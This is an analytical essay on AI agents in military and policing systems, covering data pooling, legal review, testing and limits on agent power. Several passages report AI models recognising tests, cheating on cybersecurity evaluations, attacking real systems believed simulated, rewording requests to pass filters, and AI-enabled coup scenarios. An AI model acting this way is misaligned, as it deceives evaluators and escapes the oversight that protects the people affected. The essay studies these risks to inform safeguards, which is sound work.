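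People can also remove such labels without software. In June 2025 the Trump administration sent about 4,000 National Guard troops and 700 Marines to Los Angeles after protests against immigration raids. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Opinion Granting Injunctive Relief* (2025), the troops' training materials listed twelve police functions that the Posse Comitatus Act forbids. Instructors then told the troops orally that four of these, including crowd control and security patrols, fell under a constitutional exception.

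On 10 June an Army representative emailed federal police agencies advice on wording their requests for troops. They were to write "protection" instead of "security", and "detect, monitor, and report" instead of "surveillance". The representative added that troops could not perform an activity if the agencies could not describe it in "protection" terms. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Can’t Deploy National Guard in Los Angeles, Judge Says* reports that the judge found the deployment had violated the Act, but that an appeals court paused his order.

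An agent that fills in such requests could find the same wording on its own. If the approval software rejects "surveillance" but accepts "monitoring", a model that rewrites a request until it is approved will eventually use "monitoring", without any official having decided to evade the rule. The Los Angeles email had a sender and recipients, and the state's lawyers were able to put it before a judge.

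### What a court could learn about an arrest

Suppose the police stop the owner on the quay, find rifles in the hold and make an arrest. The defence lawyer asks the judge to exclude the rifles from evidence, arguing that the military did the police's work.

The Office of Legal Counsel reviews several cases like this from American appeals courts. In one, military investigators ran a drug sting on a serviceman and also detained his civilian wife. In another, they tracked down civilians who had stolen trucks and copper wire from a naval base. In a third, they investigated a civilian who supplied drugs to a base. The courts allowed all three investigations because each served a military purpose of its own.

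That test works best when a judge can establish why an investigation took place, as in those cases, where the person who opened each one had a reason and could explain it. In the strait, the commander's order to stop arms smuggling serves both national defence and law enforcement, so government lawyers could plausibly claim a military purpose for everything the system did under it, from moving the satellite to drafting the police file.

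The satellite might still cause them difficulty. US law lets the armed forces give police any relevant information they collect during normal operations. If the satellite photographed the freighter during its usual coverage of the strait, sharing the image raises few problems. But if an agent moved the satellite to fill a gap in the police file, the defence can argue that the navy was working for the police. The image might look the same in either case, so the judge would need a record of why the agent moved the satellite.

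The intercepted message raises a different problem, because FISA requires the government to notify defendants before it uses evidence derived from such surveillance against them. A prosecutor who sees only "links to arms shipments" in the file may not know that this duty applies. The owner would then never learn of the interception and so could not challenge it, even though the prosecutor had acted honestly.

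Witnesses can fill only some of the gaps. The arresting officer can describe the file, and a naval officer can describe the order to follow the freighter, but neither knows how the software connected the owner to the cargo. If separate offices had handled the case, the lawyer could have called the analyst who made the connection, but with a shared system the court depends on an audit trail, which may not exist.

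Full answers might not help the owner much either. The Congressional Research Service's *The Posse Comitatus Act and Related Matters* observes that courts rarely exclude evidence because of violations, and that in practice compliance usually comes from "military self-restraint". The Office of Legal Counsel knows of only two prosecutions under the Act, both in 1879 and both probably ending in acquittal. The separation therefore relies heavily on officers noticing that a task belongs to the police and declining it, which an AI agent would do only if someone had designed it to.

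### Systems already in use

The nearest documented equivalent to the strait system is the version of Maven that US Northern Command, the headquarters that defends the American homeland, uses to support operations on the Mexican border. David Markowitz, the Army's chief data officer, said in Breaking Defense's *Border mission drives joint data sharing* (2025) that this version includes law-enforcement and Homeland Security data that the Army "could never legally have access to". Northern Command can hold this data because it has different legal authorities. The Army now adds its own data on personnel, training and equipment to the same system.

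Markowitz said that users keep the same identity and access rights as they move between the Army's platform and Maven. This should stop soldiers from opening police records they have no right to see, but it only governs people opening records. An agent with access to both military and police data could still include both in a summary for someone allowed to see only one, unless the software also checks what goes into the summary.

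Northern Command's border task force is starting to make forecasts as well as combine data. According to *Advancing the frontline* (Mills, 2026), Army data scientists are building models inside Maven that use border detections to forecast where commanders will need mobile radars or reaction forces. Once they have validated the models, the forecasts will help generate recommended courses of action. Their target is an accuracy of "three to five standard deviations", which is hard to interpret because a standard deviation measures the spread of numbers, not how often a forecast is right. The forecasts could also reinforce themselves, as the suspicion of the freighter did, because detections depend on where the radars are.

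Immigration enforcement offers clearer evidence of data moving from one purpose to another. 404 Media's *‘ELITE’* revealed that ELITE, an app Palantir made for US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), maps potential deportation targets, provides a dossier on each person and gives a confidence score for their current address. ICE uses it to find places where many people it might detain could be living. Fortune (2026) reports that the app's sources include data from Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. Patients gave Medicaid their details to get medical care. ICE also wants to feed commercial data from LexisNexis into a Palantir system, according to records described in *ICE to Pay LexisNexis Millions for Data to Feed to Palantir* (Cox, 2026).

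A high score for an address does not mean that the person living there is deportable or dangerous. An experienced officer would probably understand this, but many ICE officers are new. Loftus (2026) reports in *ICE Gave New Hires Access to Restricted Info on Palantir App* that the app came out as the agency was adding more than 12,000 employees, and that recruits could use it before their background checks were complete. Loftus also reports that the government never published the legally required privacy assessment.

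In its *AI Use Case Inventory*, the list of AI systems it must publish, the Department of Homeland Security describes ELITE more modestly, as generative AI that extracts addresses from records such as warrants. The department first presumed that this use was high-impact, then determined that it was not. The ACLU, a civil liberties group, argues that the inventory greatly understates the product. Both accounts may be accurate, because an inventory of AI uses need not cover the maps and databases around the AI. But anyone who relied on it to learn what ELITE does would miss most of the app.

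The White House's *Executive Order 14243* (2025) made it easier to pool data. FedScoop reported that agencies must give designated officials full access to unclassified records to find waste, fraud and abuse. A German court would probably ask whether checking a Medicaid payment and locating a patient for deportation serve the same purpose.

The best-known example of such pooling is an older one, China's Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which police and other officials use in the western region of Xinjiang. The platform gathers data about people and flags those it classes as potentially threatening. Human Rights Watch (2019) reverse-engineered the mobile app that connects officials to the platform to find out which people and behaviour it targeted. The authorities detained some of the people the platform flagged and sent them to political education camps.

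According to Human Rights Watch (2020), the platform had apparently flagged the more than 2,000 detainees from Aksu prefecture on a leaked list, and officials then evaluated them and sent them to camps. The South China Morning Post's *China’s big data policing platform ‘arbitrarily’ targets Uygurs in Xinjiang* reported that the reasons included lawful everyday behaviour such as travel and personal relationships. Human review did not protect people whom the state already wanted to detain. The findings are at least six years old and concern a policing system, so they do not show how the platform works now or whether China's armed forces share it.

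| System | What it combines | What it produces | Who acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maven at Northern Command | Military, police and Homeland Security data | A combined picture for border operations | Commanders and border agencies |
| Forecasting models in Maven | Border detections and outside factors that affect them | Forecasts, and later recommended courses of action | Commanders |
| ELITE | Medicaid and other government data | Maps, dossiers, target lists and address scores | ICE officers |
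| Xinjiang platform | Personal data from many sources | Flags on people | Police and other officials |

None of these systems, as publicly described, makes an arrest or moves a patrol by itself. Northern Command's Maven mainly combines data, and the forecasting models will add planning. ELITE and the Xinjiang platform affect individuals more directly because they help choose whom officials look for.

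### Whose cooperation force requires

Keeping institutions apart also limits what a leader can do with them. A president who wanted to use military surveillance against political opponents would need help from intelligence officers, soldiers and police, and some of them might refuse, delay or tell a journalist.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) point out in *AI-Enabled Coups* that even dictators depend on soldiers to apply force and on civil servants to run the government. They argue that advanced AI could remove this check by doing that work. A small group or even one person might then be able to seize power without soldiers or civil servants, including in an established democracy. They identify three dangers: institutional leaders could make an AI workforce loyal to them alone, someone could build in secret loyalties that are hard to detect, or a few people could gain exclusive access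 to the most capable systems.

Their argument is about AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as strategic planning, weapons development and cyber offence, which Maven and ELITE do not. But a shared military and police system could still weaken the check in a smaller way, by reducing the number of people who have to agree. If the police can already see what the military has collected, they don't have to ask a naval intelligence officer to hand it over. The administrator who sets the access rights may then be the person whose consent matters most.

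Armed forces still need many people, though, and the recent American cases support this objection. The Los Angeles deployment took about 4,700 troops, and ICE introduced ELITE while hiring thousands of officers. So far the software has accompanied a larger workforce. A leader who did replace people with AI would also have to trust the AI completely. A reader of *AI-enabled coups* pointed out in a comment that such a leader could not easily use humans to control the AI, and so might make it easier for a misaligned system to take power for itself.

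But needing many people is a check only if they know what they are taking part in and are willing to object. An ICE officer with an address and a score may not know that the address came from a health programme. In Los Angeles, people did know the law. At a briefing on the day Trump called up the Guard, William Harrington, a civilian deputy chief of staff, said that federalised troops could not do police work, and everyone present agreed. The Pentagon then told the task force that some of that work fell under an exception, and the troops are not known to have reported any violations. The people involved went along with the deployment, but they could later testify about it.

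Defenders of shared systems can also argue that separation has risks. Before the attacks of 11 September 2001, American agencies failed to share important information about the hijackers, partly because of barriers between intelligence and criminal investigation. Separating the data completely would bring that danger back. The strait task force should be able to tell the police about a ship full of rifles, but it can do this without the police and the navy sharing a memory, as long as there is a way to pass on a warning with its source attached.

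Existing law also binds officials whatever software they use. Somin (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Rules Trump Illegally Federalized National Guard in Los Angeles*, reports that on 23 October 2026 an appeals court found Trump's use of the Guard in Los Angeles probably illegal and held that judges can review such decisions with only limited deference to the president. This protection is important, but the ruling came sixteen months after the troops arrived and months after the deployment had ended. The Brennan Center wants Congress to strengthen the Posse Comitatus Act, which it considers too weak because the Act has many exceptions and is poorly enforced.

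California could sue because it could see soldiers on its streets. The freighter's owner might never find out that the police had received an intelligence summary. If the police investigated the owner but did not bring charges, there would be no trial at which the owner could ask whether they had received one.

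## Why testing and legal review do not fit

The freighter's owner may never face a trial, so a court may never examine how the system picked out the ship. That makes the checks armed forces carry out before using a system, mainly testing and legal review, more important. Both work best when someone can state in advance what the system is for, which is difficult with an agent that turns each new order into its own list of tasks.

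### How a single-purpose weapon wins approval

The Phalanx, a rapid-firing gun that protects US Navy ships from missiles at close range, entered service in 1980. During an engagement, it searches for threats, evaluates and tracks them, fires, and checks whether it has destroyed them, all without operator input (Sari, *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapons Systems*, 2026).

Approving a single-purpose weapon, such as a ship's defensive gun, is fairly orderly. Planners write down the task, which is to destroy missiles that get past the ship's other defences. Engineers set the conditions in which the gun must work, such as speeds, ranges and weather. Testers fire it at target drones in those conditions and count the hits. Lawyers ask whether crews can direct it at military targets, whether it causes needless suffering and what restrictions it needs, for example near airliners. Officials then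 approve it for that use, and anyone who changes the software has to show that the gun still passes.

Testers can also work out how much evidence they need. If a system completes 300 independent trials without a failure, they can be 95 per cent confident that it fails less than 1 per cent of the time under the conditions they tested. That result may not hold under other conditions. The Patriot's test conditions suited a heavy missile attack, and they were a poor guide to how it would perform among many friendly aircraft.

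Some weapons that choose their own targets also fit this procedure. Israel's Harpy circles over an area, compares the radar signals it detects with a stored library of hostile air-defence radars, and dives on a match. In *Target Selection by Machines* (Lieber Institute, 2026), Sari explains that before launch, people classify such radars as lawful targets, assemble the library and set the confidence a match requires. Because a reviewer can inspect that work and the Harpy's task is fixed, it may be easier to approve than an agent that only gives advice.

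### Open-ended tasks and multiplying combinations

An order to stop arms smuggling through a strait doesn't specify which tasks the AI system will perform. Depending on what it finds, the system might compare photographs of ships, read a company's accounts or draft a police file. Testers can score a ship detector against photographs with known contents, but they have no correct plan to compare the system's plan with. Three experienced officers might draw up three different plans, and a panel grading the plans would be slow and might disagree.

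The number of possible tool sequences also grows quickly. A system that has ten tools and uses five in a row, with repeats allowed, can follow 10^5, or 100,000, different sequences. An administrator might connect an eleventh tool in five minutes, which would raise the total to 161,051, an increase of 61 per cent. Testing each of the original sequences 300 times would require 30 million trials. If each trial took a minute and computers ran a thousand at a time, the testing would take about three weeks.

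The figure of 100,000 overstates the problem. Three weeks of testing could be feasible, and sensible testers would do much less, because many orderings make no sense. Many faults also arise when one tool's output misleads the next, and testers can look for those by checking only 100 ordered pairs. But tests of pairs would miss errors that take more steps to develop, as when an agent counts a police file as a second source for a match, although the file is based on that same match. A count of tools also leaves out the messages, images and orders that the system might receive, which nobody can list in full.

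The loose meaning of "agent" also makes testing and legal review harder. CSIS warns that evaluation teams may not know which safety cases or legal reviews apply to a product that could be classed as a planning aid, an autonomous platform or a new team member.

Many agents never reach an evaluation team. Armed forces usually do legal reviews and quality checks during procurement, according to a summary of research by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute on the website of UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. But Pentagon staff have built more than half a million agents on GenAI.mil, a platform that was already in service. A review of the platform could not have covered an agent that a lieutenant built six months later. Skipping review may be acceptable for agents that draft office memos, but not for one whose summary is used to support a decision to board a ship.

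### One update changes every function

Secretary Hegseth's January 2026 strategy leaves little time for testing. In the Department of War memorandum, he told the Pentagon's AI office to agree with vendors on a delivery schedule that would let the department field the newest models within 30 days of their release, and he made this a primary criterion for buying models. Read literally, the memorandum requires the department to be able to deploy new models within 30 days, but does not require it to install every new model regardless of test results.

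The rest of the memorandum favours speed, however. Hegseth listed "test and evaluation and certification" among the areas where officials must remove blockers. He ordered monthly reports on how fast the main projects deploy AI, but set no equivalent measure of how thoroughly anyone tests it. He also wanted designs that let other companies replace components without the main contractor's help. AI contracts, he wrote, should permit "any lawful use". That wording sets no operating envelope, so the department has to define one itself.

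A change to the Phalanx's software affects how one gun does its job. If all five agents in the strait run on the same model, an update changes how they read messages, weigh sources, draft police files and decide when to ask the commander. The new model could be better on average but worse at one of these tasks. If a thorough trial of the whole system takes three months and a new model arrives every month, the testers will report on a model three versions behind the one in use.

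Keeping a tested model instead of adopting a newer one can also be risky. In Anthropic's simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, newer models took severely harmful actions much less often, so a unit that kept its tested model would have kept the more dangerous one. A unit could instead run the new model alongside the old one on the same live work and compare their results before letting the new one act. A month of this would reveal the common differences but probably not the rare ones.

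The system's behavior can also change without an update. A test run before last month's rifle seizure would not have shown how the agent now scores the company's other ships.

### Which rules cover a system that only prepares options

Most of the rules depend on whether something is a weapon, but the one in the last row of the table concerns the people who plan an attack.

| Rule | What it applies to | Does it cover a system that only prepares options? |
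|---|---|---|
| US Directive 3000.09, 2023 revision | Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems, except cyber capabilities | No, unless the function is part of a weapon system |
| Article 36 of Additional Protocol I | New weapons, means and methods of warfare | Disputed |
| Text from the UN talks on autonomous weapons | Weapons with components that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator's intervention | No, and the text is not binding |
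| Article 57 of Additional Protocol I | People who plan or decide on an attack | It binds the people who use the system, but does not specifically require tests of the software |

Directive 3000.09 is the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons. The definition Sari quotes covers weapons that, once activated, can "select and engage targets" without further input from an operator. The department revised the directive in January 2023, and *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict* (Annett and Giordano, 2025) still treated that revision as current in September 2025. The directive requires realistic testing, new tests after software changes, and designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" over force, but it does not require a person to approve every shot. Senior officials must also approve certain weapons before development and again before fielding.

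The directive excludes cyberspace capabilities, unarmed platforms and systems that are not weapon systems. Agent Network, as officials describe it, therefore appears to fall outside the directive, as does ECHOTRIBBLE, the Army's planned cyberattack programme.

The directive covers *semi-autonomous* weapons, which engage only targets an operator has selected, including weapons that find and rank targets for the operator. A ranking program built into a missile launcher must therefore meet the directive's testing rules, but the same program run as separate staff software need not, even though officers might rely on it for many more strikes. Other Pentagon rules on buying and testing software still apply to the staff software, but Hegseth's waiver board can set aside any that are not in statute. On a plain reading, the board can also waive the directive's requirements unless Congress writes them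 into law.

Annett and Giordano consider the directive insufficient and want the department to review it every two to three years. If models arrive monthly, 24 to 36 would arrive between reviews. Annett and Giordano would also give systems that gather and classify intelligence more freedom than those that designate targets. This is a reasonable way to rank direct danger, but it would put lighter controls on the stage where the Minab error began.

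Article 36 of a 1977 treaty on the protection of war victims requires the treaty's parties to determine whether international law would prohibit a new weapon, means or method of warfare in some or all circumstances. Each state conducts its own reviews and need not publish them. The United States never joined the treaty but reviews its weapons under its own policy.

Whether an agent that prepares options needs a legal review depends on how broadly a state reads "means or method of warfare". A broad reading covers software that picks targets, because picking targets is part of how a force attacks. This reading fits the purpose of the rule better, but no international body can impose it. A state could still argue that the software harms nobody and that its lawyers will review the weapons that carry out the strikes. Even the broad reading would not help the freighter's owner, since stopping smugglers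 in peacetime is not warfare.

Even a willing lawyer would struggle to complete the review. Lawyers can assess a gun by its normal use, but an agent's use changes with every order. They could instead approve a class of orders, such as searching for armed vessels at sea, and require a new review before anyone connected the agent to police files.

The newest text from the UN talks on autonomous weapons is the December 2025 draft of GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025). It asks states to review any change that significantly affects how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets, and to ensure that weapons cannot significantly alter their own mission parameters without human involvement. A rule like this would suit an agent that rewrites its own sub-goals, but only if the agent is part of a weapon.

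Later drafts set stricter requirements for testing. Human Rights Watch had objected to the removal of a passage on traceable and explainable effects. By July 2026, the draft required the weapons' operation to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable, and called for tests in realistic and variable environments, according to the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) in its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). The ICRC welcomed this but objected that the draft did not ban weapons that target people.

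The ICRC also wanted to restore a limit to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. Its example was a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then returns to normal service. Testers can check whether software recognises a tank, but the bus looks the same whether or not it is carrying soldiers. The Minab school, once part of a naval base, posed a similar problem.

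On 4 September 2026 the chair of the talks put on record that the group's definition depends on what a system "is capable of", not its primary function or intended purpose, according to an automatic United Nations transcript. This helps with systems that have broad authority. If an orchestration layer can find boats, choose among them and order armed drones to fire without an operator, calling it decision support does not take it outside the definition. Davidovic notes that the Pentagon has offered a $100 million prize for software that directs autonomous vehicles through plain language, so it is plausible that such a layer could be connected to armed drones. The definition is harder to apply to a system that could fire but waits for a person only because of a setting that an administrator can switch off.

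The chair also distinguished between a particular formation that personnel have identified and a category from which the system chooses. A weapon selects its own targets if a commander approves an attack on "smugglers' boats" and the weapon decides which boats qualify, but not if the commander picks out three boats at a pier. If an agent proposes the three boats and the commander accepts, the definition treats this as a human selection, which Davidovic disputes.

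The group adopted its report by consensus, according to the chair's remarks to a preparatory committee in another United Nations transcript. AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) called the agreement a first step towards talks on a possible treaty. Türkiye joined the consensus on the understanding that the text creates no new legal obligations, and said it would conduct legal reviews only as its existing obligations require.

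According to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), the review conference in November extended the talks by two years instead of opening negotiations, and made no commitment to binding rules. Brazil, Austria and five other countries had proposed negotiations, but decisions need consensus, so any one state can block them.

Article 57 comes closest to covering an agent that prepares options. It requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. Sari divides this duty into gathering information, assessing its reliability, classifying the target legally, and confirming that the object about to be hit is the one that was classified. A fusion agent would do most of the first two tasks, and its summary would influence the other two. The commander is still bound by the duty but may be relying on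 software that no weapons rule required anyone to test.

In the Lieber Institute article, Sari would let an autonomous weapon perform a verification task only if its operator can anticipate how it will perform and account afterwards for how it did. The same standard would make sense for an agent that advises, since the verification task is the same whether the software or a pilot releases the bomb.

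### Models that recognise a test

Unlike a gun, a language model may notice that it is being tested and give the answer its evaluators expect. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 and found that in 96 per cent of cases the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). OpenAI also says that its newer models can often tell when they are in a test, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026).

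The model's suspicion was correct, but the 96 per cent figure does not show that it made the model behave better. A tester would also need to know how often the model suspects a test during real work. If it does so everywhere, its conduct in tests could still be a fair guide to its conduct in service, but good results may be weak evidence if it suspects a test only when it is being tested.

Military use adds the opposite danger, that an agent will mistake a real operation for an exercise. Armed forces design exercises to look like war, so an agent that has been through many of them has some reason to assume it is in another. In the incidents that Anthropic disclosed, Mythos 5 attacked real systems while writing that its surroundings were simulated. An agent that passed its trials because it recognised them as tests could therefore still act recklessly in a war that it took for an exercise.

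Volkswagen's diesel cars are a partial precedent for AI models that behave differently when they detect a test. The cars' software recognised emissions tests and cleaned the exhaust properly only then, and researchers exposed the difference by measuring emissions on the road. But engineers wrote that software deliberately, and investigators could find the instructions in the code. A model's ability to recognise tests comes from training, so there is no single line of code that engineers could delete to remove it.

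More realistic tests are one answer, but they can be dangerous. AISI gave agents internet access in a cyber test because a real attacker would have it, and in a small number of runs the agents acted against real people and systems. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how the institute paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened internet access, added live monitoring and reconsidered the design of the tests before resuming most of its work. These changes were sensible, but a more closed test may be easier for a model to recognise as a test. An army testing a cyber agent would face the same trade-off between realism and safety.

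Test scores can also mislead because models cheat. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports on an AISI study of cybersecurity tests in which the models rarely admitted what they had done. When a configuration mistake made one task impossible, the model kept trying and ran code on an outside service to try to reach the institute's own test systems, which set off a security alert. AISI treats its counts of cheating as minimums because its automated monitor may have missed some attempts. A defence ministry that bought a model based on its scores could be paying partly for its skill at cheating on tests.

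### What staged trials and exercises can cover

Armed forces train junior officers, watch them in exercises and widen their authority as they prove reliable, rather than testing them on every order they might receive. Supporters of AI agents can reasonably propose the same approach for software, and the Army's cyber command says it will gradually loosen its agents' restrictions.

In the strait, the task force could first run the agents alongside the staff for several months without acting on their output. It could then let the agents redirect one satellite for a few hours a day, and only later let them draft police files. Each stage would provide evidence from real work, which has fewer signs of being a test. If the agents performed badly, the task force could stop before giving them much power.

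Trials with whole teams can find faults that tests of the model alone would miss. Organisers could plant a false port log in an exercise and see whether any officer calls the harbour to check it. They could also withhold a genuine log and see whether anyone asks for it. CSIS wants studies of whether an agent improves the quality and pace of an organisation's decisions and how it affects accountability. The UN's disarmament research institute has written realistic scenarios about autonomous weapons, with legal questions, and UNODA lists workshops that used them in 2026. Defence ministries could write similar scenarios for agents that advise.

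Hegseth's memorandum supports some of this. He wants continuous field experiments with feedback from operators within days, and has ordered a review of funding for exercises that make no meaningful use of AI. Frequent experiments could produce more evidence than one large trial every few years, provided someone records the failures and has the authority to delay an update.

Testing can continue once a system is in service. If the navy boards 100 ships that the software gave an 80 per cent chance of carrying arms and finds arms on 40 of them, the score is far too high. These boardings would not show how many smugglers the system had missed. To estimate that number, the navy would also have to board some unflagged ships at random, which would take up patrol time and delay innocent crews.

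Monitoring software can block an action before it does harm, but armed forces should not treat it as a settled technology. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) notes that many monitoring methods are new and their limits poorly understood. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) found that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

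All these methods are likely to miss rare errors until they happen. If a system makes a disastrous mistake once in 10,000 tasks, a trial of 1,000 tasks has about a 90 per cent chance of finding none. By mid-April, Pentagon staff had run their GenAI.mil agents 1.1 million times, mostly for office work. At the same error rate, that many tasks would produce about 110 disastrous mistakes.

Peacetime trials also cannot reproduce a war against an enemy who studies the system. Smugglers might learn to leave their transmitters on, while a hostile navy could plant messages to mislead the agents and change those messages every week. A task force that had tested its software on ten suspect ships a day would know little about how the software, or the officers who approve its proposals, would cope with hundreds of targets a day. It might not discover a fault until a strike had hit the wrong building.

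## Limiting what one system may do

Trials will miss some faults, so armed forces also need to limit the damage a faulty system can do. Such limits can work even when nobody has found the fault. If the agent that reads port logs cannot write to police records, it cannot put a false match into them, even if it misreads a log.

### Six limits, applied to the strait

In the most familiar arrangement, each function has its own system and people carry results from one to the next. An intelligence officer reads the report on the freighter and decides whether to send it to the navy, the cyber team or the police. Each organisation enforces the separation because it controls its own software. People at each handover can question the match, as in the older version of the strait case. This arrangement is also the slowest. If four handovers take half an hour each, a freighter making 12 knots covers 24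 nautical miles in that time. Handovers fail when people forward reports they haven't read, or when nobody forwards anything, as happened with the analyst's note about the Minab school.

A second approach keeps the agents but gives each one only the data and tools its task needs. Administrators set these access limits and ordinary software enforces them. The agent that drafts police files could read harbour records but not intercepted messages. No agent could use the password in the stored email, because none would have a tool for connecting to the freight company's network. Setting the limits causes delay mostly at the start, and again whenever an agent needs new data or tools. The limits fail when an agent inherits a person's access rights, as Amazon's Kiro did. They also fail when an agent with wide access includes restricted information in a summary for one with narrow access, which is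 hard to prevent because summarising is much of what the agents are for.

Permissions can also expire. The commander might let an agent redirect a satellite over one stretch of water for four hours, after which the software withdraws the permission unless an officer renews it. Stored data can expire too. If the record of last month's rifles had expired after two weeks, it would not have raised the score of every ship the company owns, though the task force might also have lost a genuine lead. If five agents each hold four permissions that last one eight-hour shift, officers must make 60 renewals a day, which takes an hour at a minute each. Anyone who renews that many permissions will probably soon stop reading them, so short expiry times are better kept for a few risky permissions. Designers must also decide what an agent does when its permission expires, because an agent steering a drone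 should not simply stop steering.

Code outside the language model enforces fixed rules by inspecting each proposed action and blocking any that breaks one. Engineers write the rules, and the code applies them in milliseconds, regardless of the model's conclusions about its situation. One rule could reject any police file containing an item with no source or legal authority attached. Another could stop the system from counting two reports as independent when both rest on the same match, and a third could cap the number of actions that are hard to undo. But code can enforce only what it can recognise, so it can detect that a satellite has moved but not that a frightened captain is innocent. A rule that checks an agent's description of an action is also easy to evade, as when "monitor" replaced "surveillance" in the Los Angeles requests, so the code should check what the tool will do.

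A force can also use one model to make proposals and a different one to check them. The procurement office has to buy the second model from another supplier, and engineers have to make sure the orchestration layer cannot skip it. In the earlier example, 20 of the 100 flagged ships were innocent. If the checking model receives the evidence without the first model's conclusion, and challenges half of the wrong matches and a tenth of the right ones, an officer has 18 challenges to look into. That takes about three hours at ten minutes each, and ten innocent ships remain unchallenged. The method works less well if the two models tend to miss the same things. In Payne's war games, models from three companies all avoided every concession.

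Finally, a government can ban a use, for example by forbidding any agent to draft a police file from military intelligence. Courts enforce the ban if it comes from a statute, inspectors if it comes from an order, and suppliers if it comes from a contract. A ban does not slow permitted work, but the military loses whatever the banned use offered, such as a quick warning to the police. A ban also fails in cases its definitions don't clearly cover, such as a "summary for law-enforcement partners" that may or may not count as a police file.

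The limits differ most in whether they prevent the original mistake, in which an agent dismisses the port log, or only contain it.

| Limit | Could it catch the misread port log? | What else would it stop in the strait? |
|---|---|---|
| Separate systems with human handovers | Yes, if someone asks about the match | The automatic flow of the match into the police file |
| Access only to necessary data and tools | No | Use of the stored password; intercepted messages reaching the police agent directly |
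| Permissions that expire | No | An old seizure raising every later score; an open-ended watch on one ship |
| Fixed rules outside the model | Only if a rule flags conflicting sources | Unsourced claims; one match counted as two |
| Different models to propose and check | Yes, if the checker sees the log and does not share the error | Some unsupported boarding proposals |
| Ban on police files drawn from military intelligence | No | The police file, and any arrest based on it |

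For the strait, access limits and fixed rules look like the best place to start because they add little delay once they are running. Human handovers are worth the delay at the boundary with the police, where a mistake can get someone detained.

### Many services or one agent

Eric Drexler, an engineer then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, made the theoretical case for bounded systems in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), before today's agents existed. He thought AI research was neither likely nor bound to produce a single agent pursuing its own goals over long periods, which was how much of the writing on AI risk at the time imagined advanced AI.

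Drexler argued that engineers build systems to do particular tasks, such as translating a text or designing a part, with limited time and computing power. They can also automate the work of building such systems, one task at a time. The result could be a collection of services that together can do almost anything people ask, including developing new services, without any one of them needing broad goals of its own. People would choose which services to combine, and could use some services to check others. Drexler also argued that such checkers need not collude, because developers can give them different training, different information and no shared memory.

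A military version would have one service that classifies ships, another that plans satellite passes and a third that translates messages. Each would stop when it finished its task. These services would be much easier to test than a system ordered to stop smuggling, because each would have its own operating envelope.

The main objection is that linked services can behave as one system. Each of the five agents in the strait has a fairly narrow job, but the orchestration layer gives them a common goal, a shared memory stores what each one finds, and each agent's output determines what the others do next. Together they search for the freighter, react to its movements and revise their plan, with much the same effect on the captain as if a single program had done it.

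Drexler's proposal therefore depends on how the services are linked. A classifier has a bounded effect on the next service if it passes on only a label, a source and an error rate, but not if it writes freely into a memory that every agent reads. People can also break the loop by deciding which result goes where, but this brings back some of the delay that the force linked the services to avoid.

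Military buyers have good reasons to remove the breaks between separate systems. Linking systems saves staff time, and the Pentagon has already replaced several separate data systems with Maven. A force that buys separate services may own one joined system a few years later without having decided to, unless someone has the job of refusing new connections.

### Keeping generative AI out of weapon control

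Missy Cummings, a former US Navy fighter pilot who is now a professor at George Mason University, argues in *Prohibiting Generative AI in any Form of Weapon Control* (2025) that governments should forbid the use of generative AI, which includes language models, to control or guide any weapon. Her main reason is that these models are unreliable. They produce likely continuations of their input, and sometimes produce false statements with no sign of doubt. In a weapon, such errors could kill civilians or friendly troops.

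Compliance with the proposal would be easy to check. An official can much more easily establish whether a language model sends commands to a missile launcher than whether a commander exercised enough judgment. The proposal would also still allow older, narrower kinds of AI for tasks such as tracking incoming missiles.

One objection to a permanent ban is that models improve, so a ban based on today's error rates could eventually keep a less reliable system in service. The Patriot's conventional software also misidentified friendly aircraft. A ban could last only until a model passed a demanding test, although that condition is harder to apply if models can recognise when they are being tested.

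A more serious problem is that the ban may begin too late in the kill chain. If a language model picks the target and a conventional computer guides the missile, no generative AI controls the weapon, yet false output from the model can still lead to deaths. Extending the ban to target selection would close this gap but would also forbid much of what Agent Network is meant to do. Cummings's rule would have changed nothing in the strait, where no agent controls a weapon. It is still worth having for the narrower danger of generative AI controlling a weapon.

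### Agents that refuse unlawful orders

In *Law-Following AI* (2025), O'Keefe and colleagues propose that developers build legal limits into AI agents, designing them to obey a broad set of laws and to refuse users' orders to break one. They worry about "AI henchmen", agents that are loyal to their users but willing to commit crimes for them. They argue that the law could give agents duties without giving them rights or treating them as persons. They consider government agents especially important, because software that merely obeys would carry out illegal orders that some officials and soldiers would refuse.

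In the strait, such an agent might decline to add the intercepted message to a police file until a lawyer confirmed that this was allowed. It would do this at any hour, no matter how many files it had already processed, and career concerns would not affect its decision.

But someone has to tell the agent what the law is. The executive branch issues its own legal opinions, and the instructors in Los Angeles told troops that an exception covered some forbidden tasks. An agent trained to accept official interpretations would have accepted that exception. If the agent overruled official interpretations instead, it would put a company's reading of the law above the government's, which few armed forces would tolerate.

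The agent may also get the facts wrong. Whether an attack is lawful often depends on who is in a building, and an enemy could plant messages that make a barracks look like a clinic so that the agent refuses to help. Limits on access add to the problem, because an agent that sees only one step of a plan, such as "photograph this house every hour", may be unable to tell that the whole plan is unlawful. Giving it enough information to judge would mean giving it more of the access that the other limits take away.

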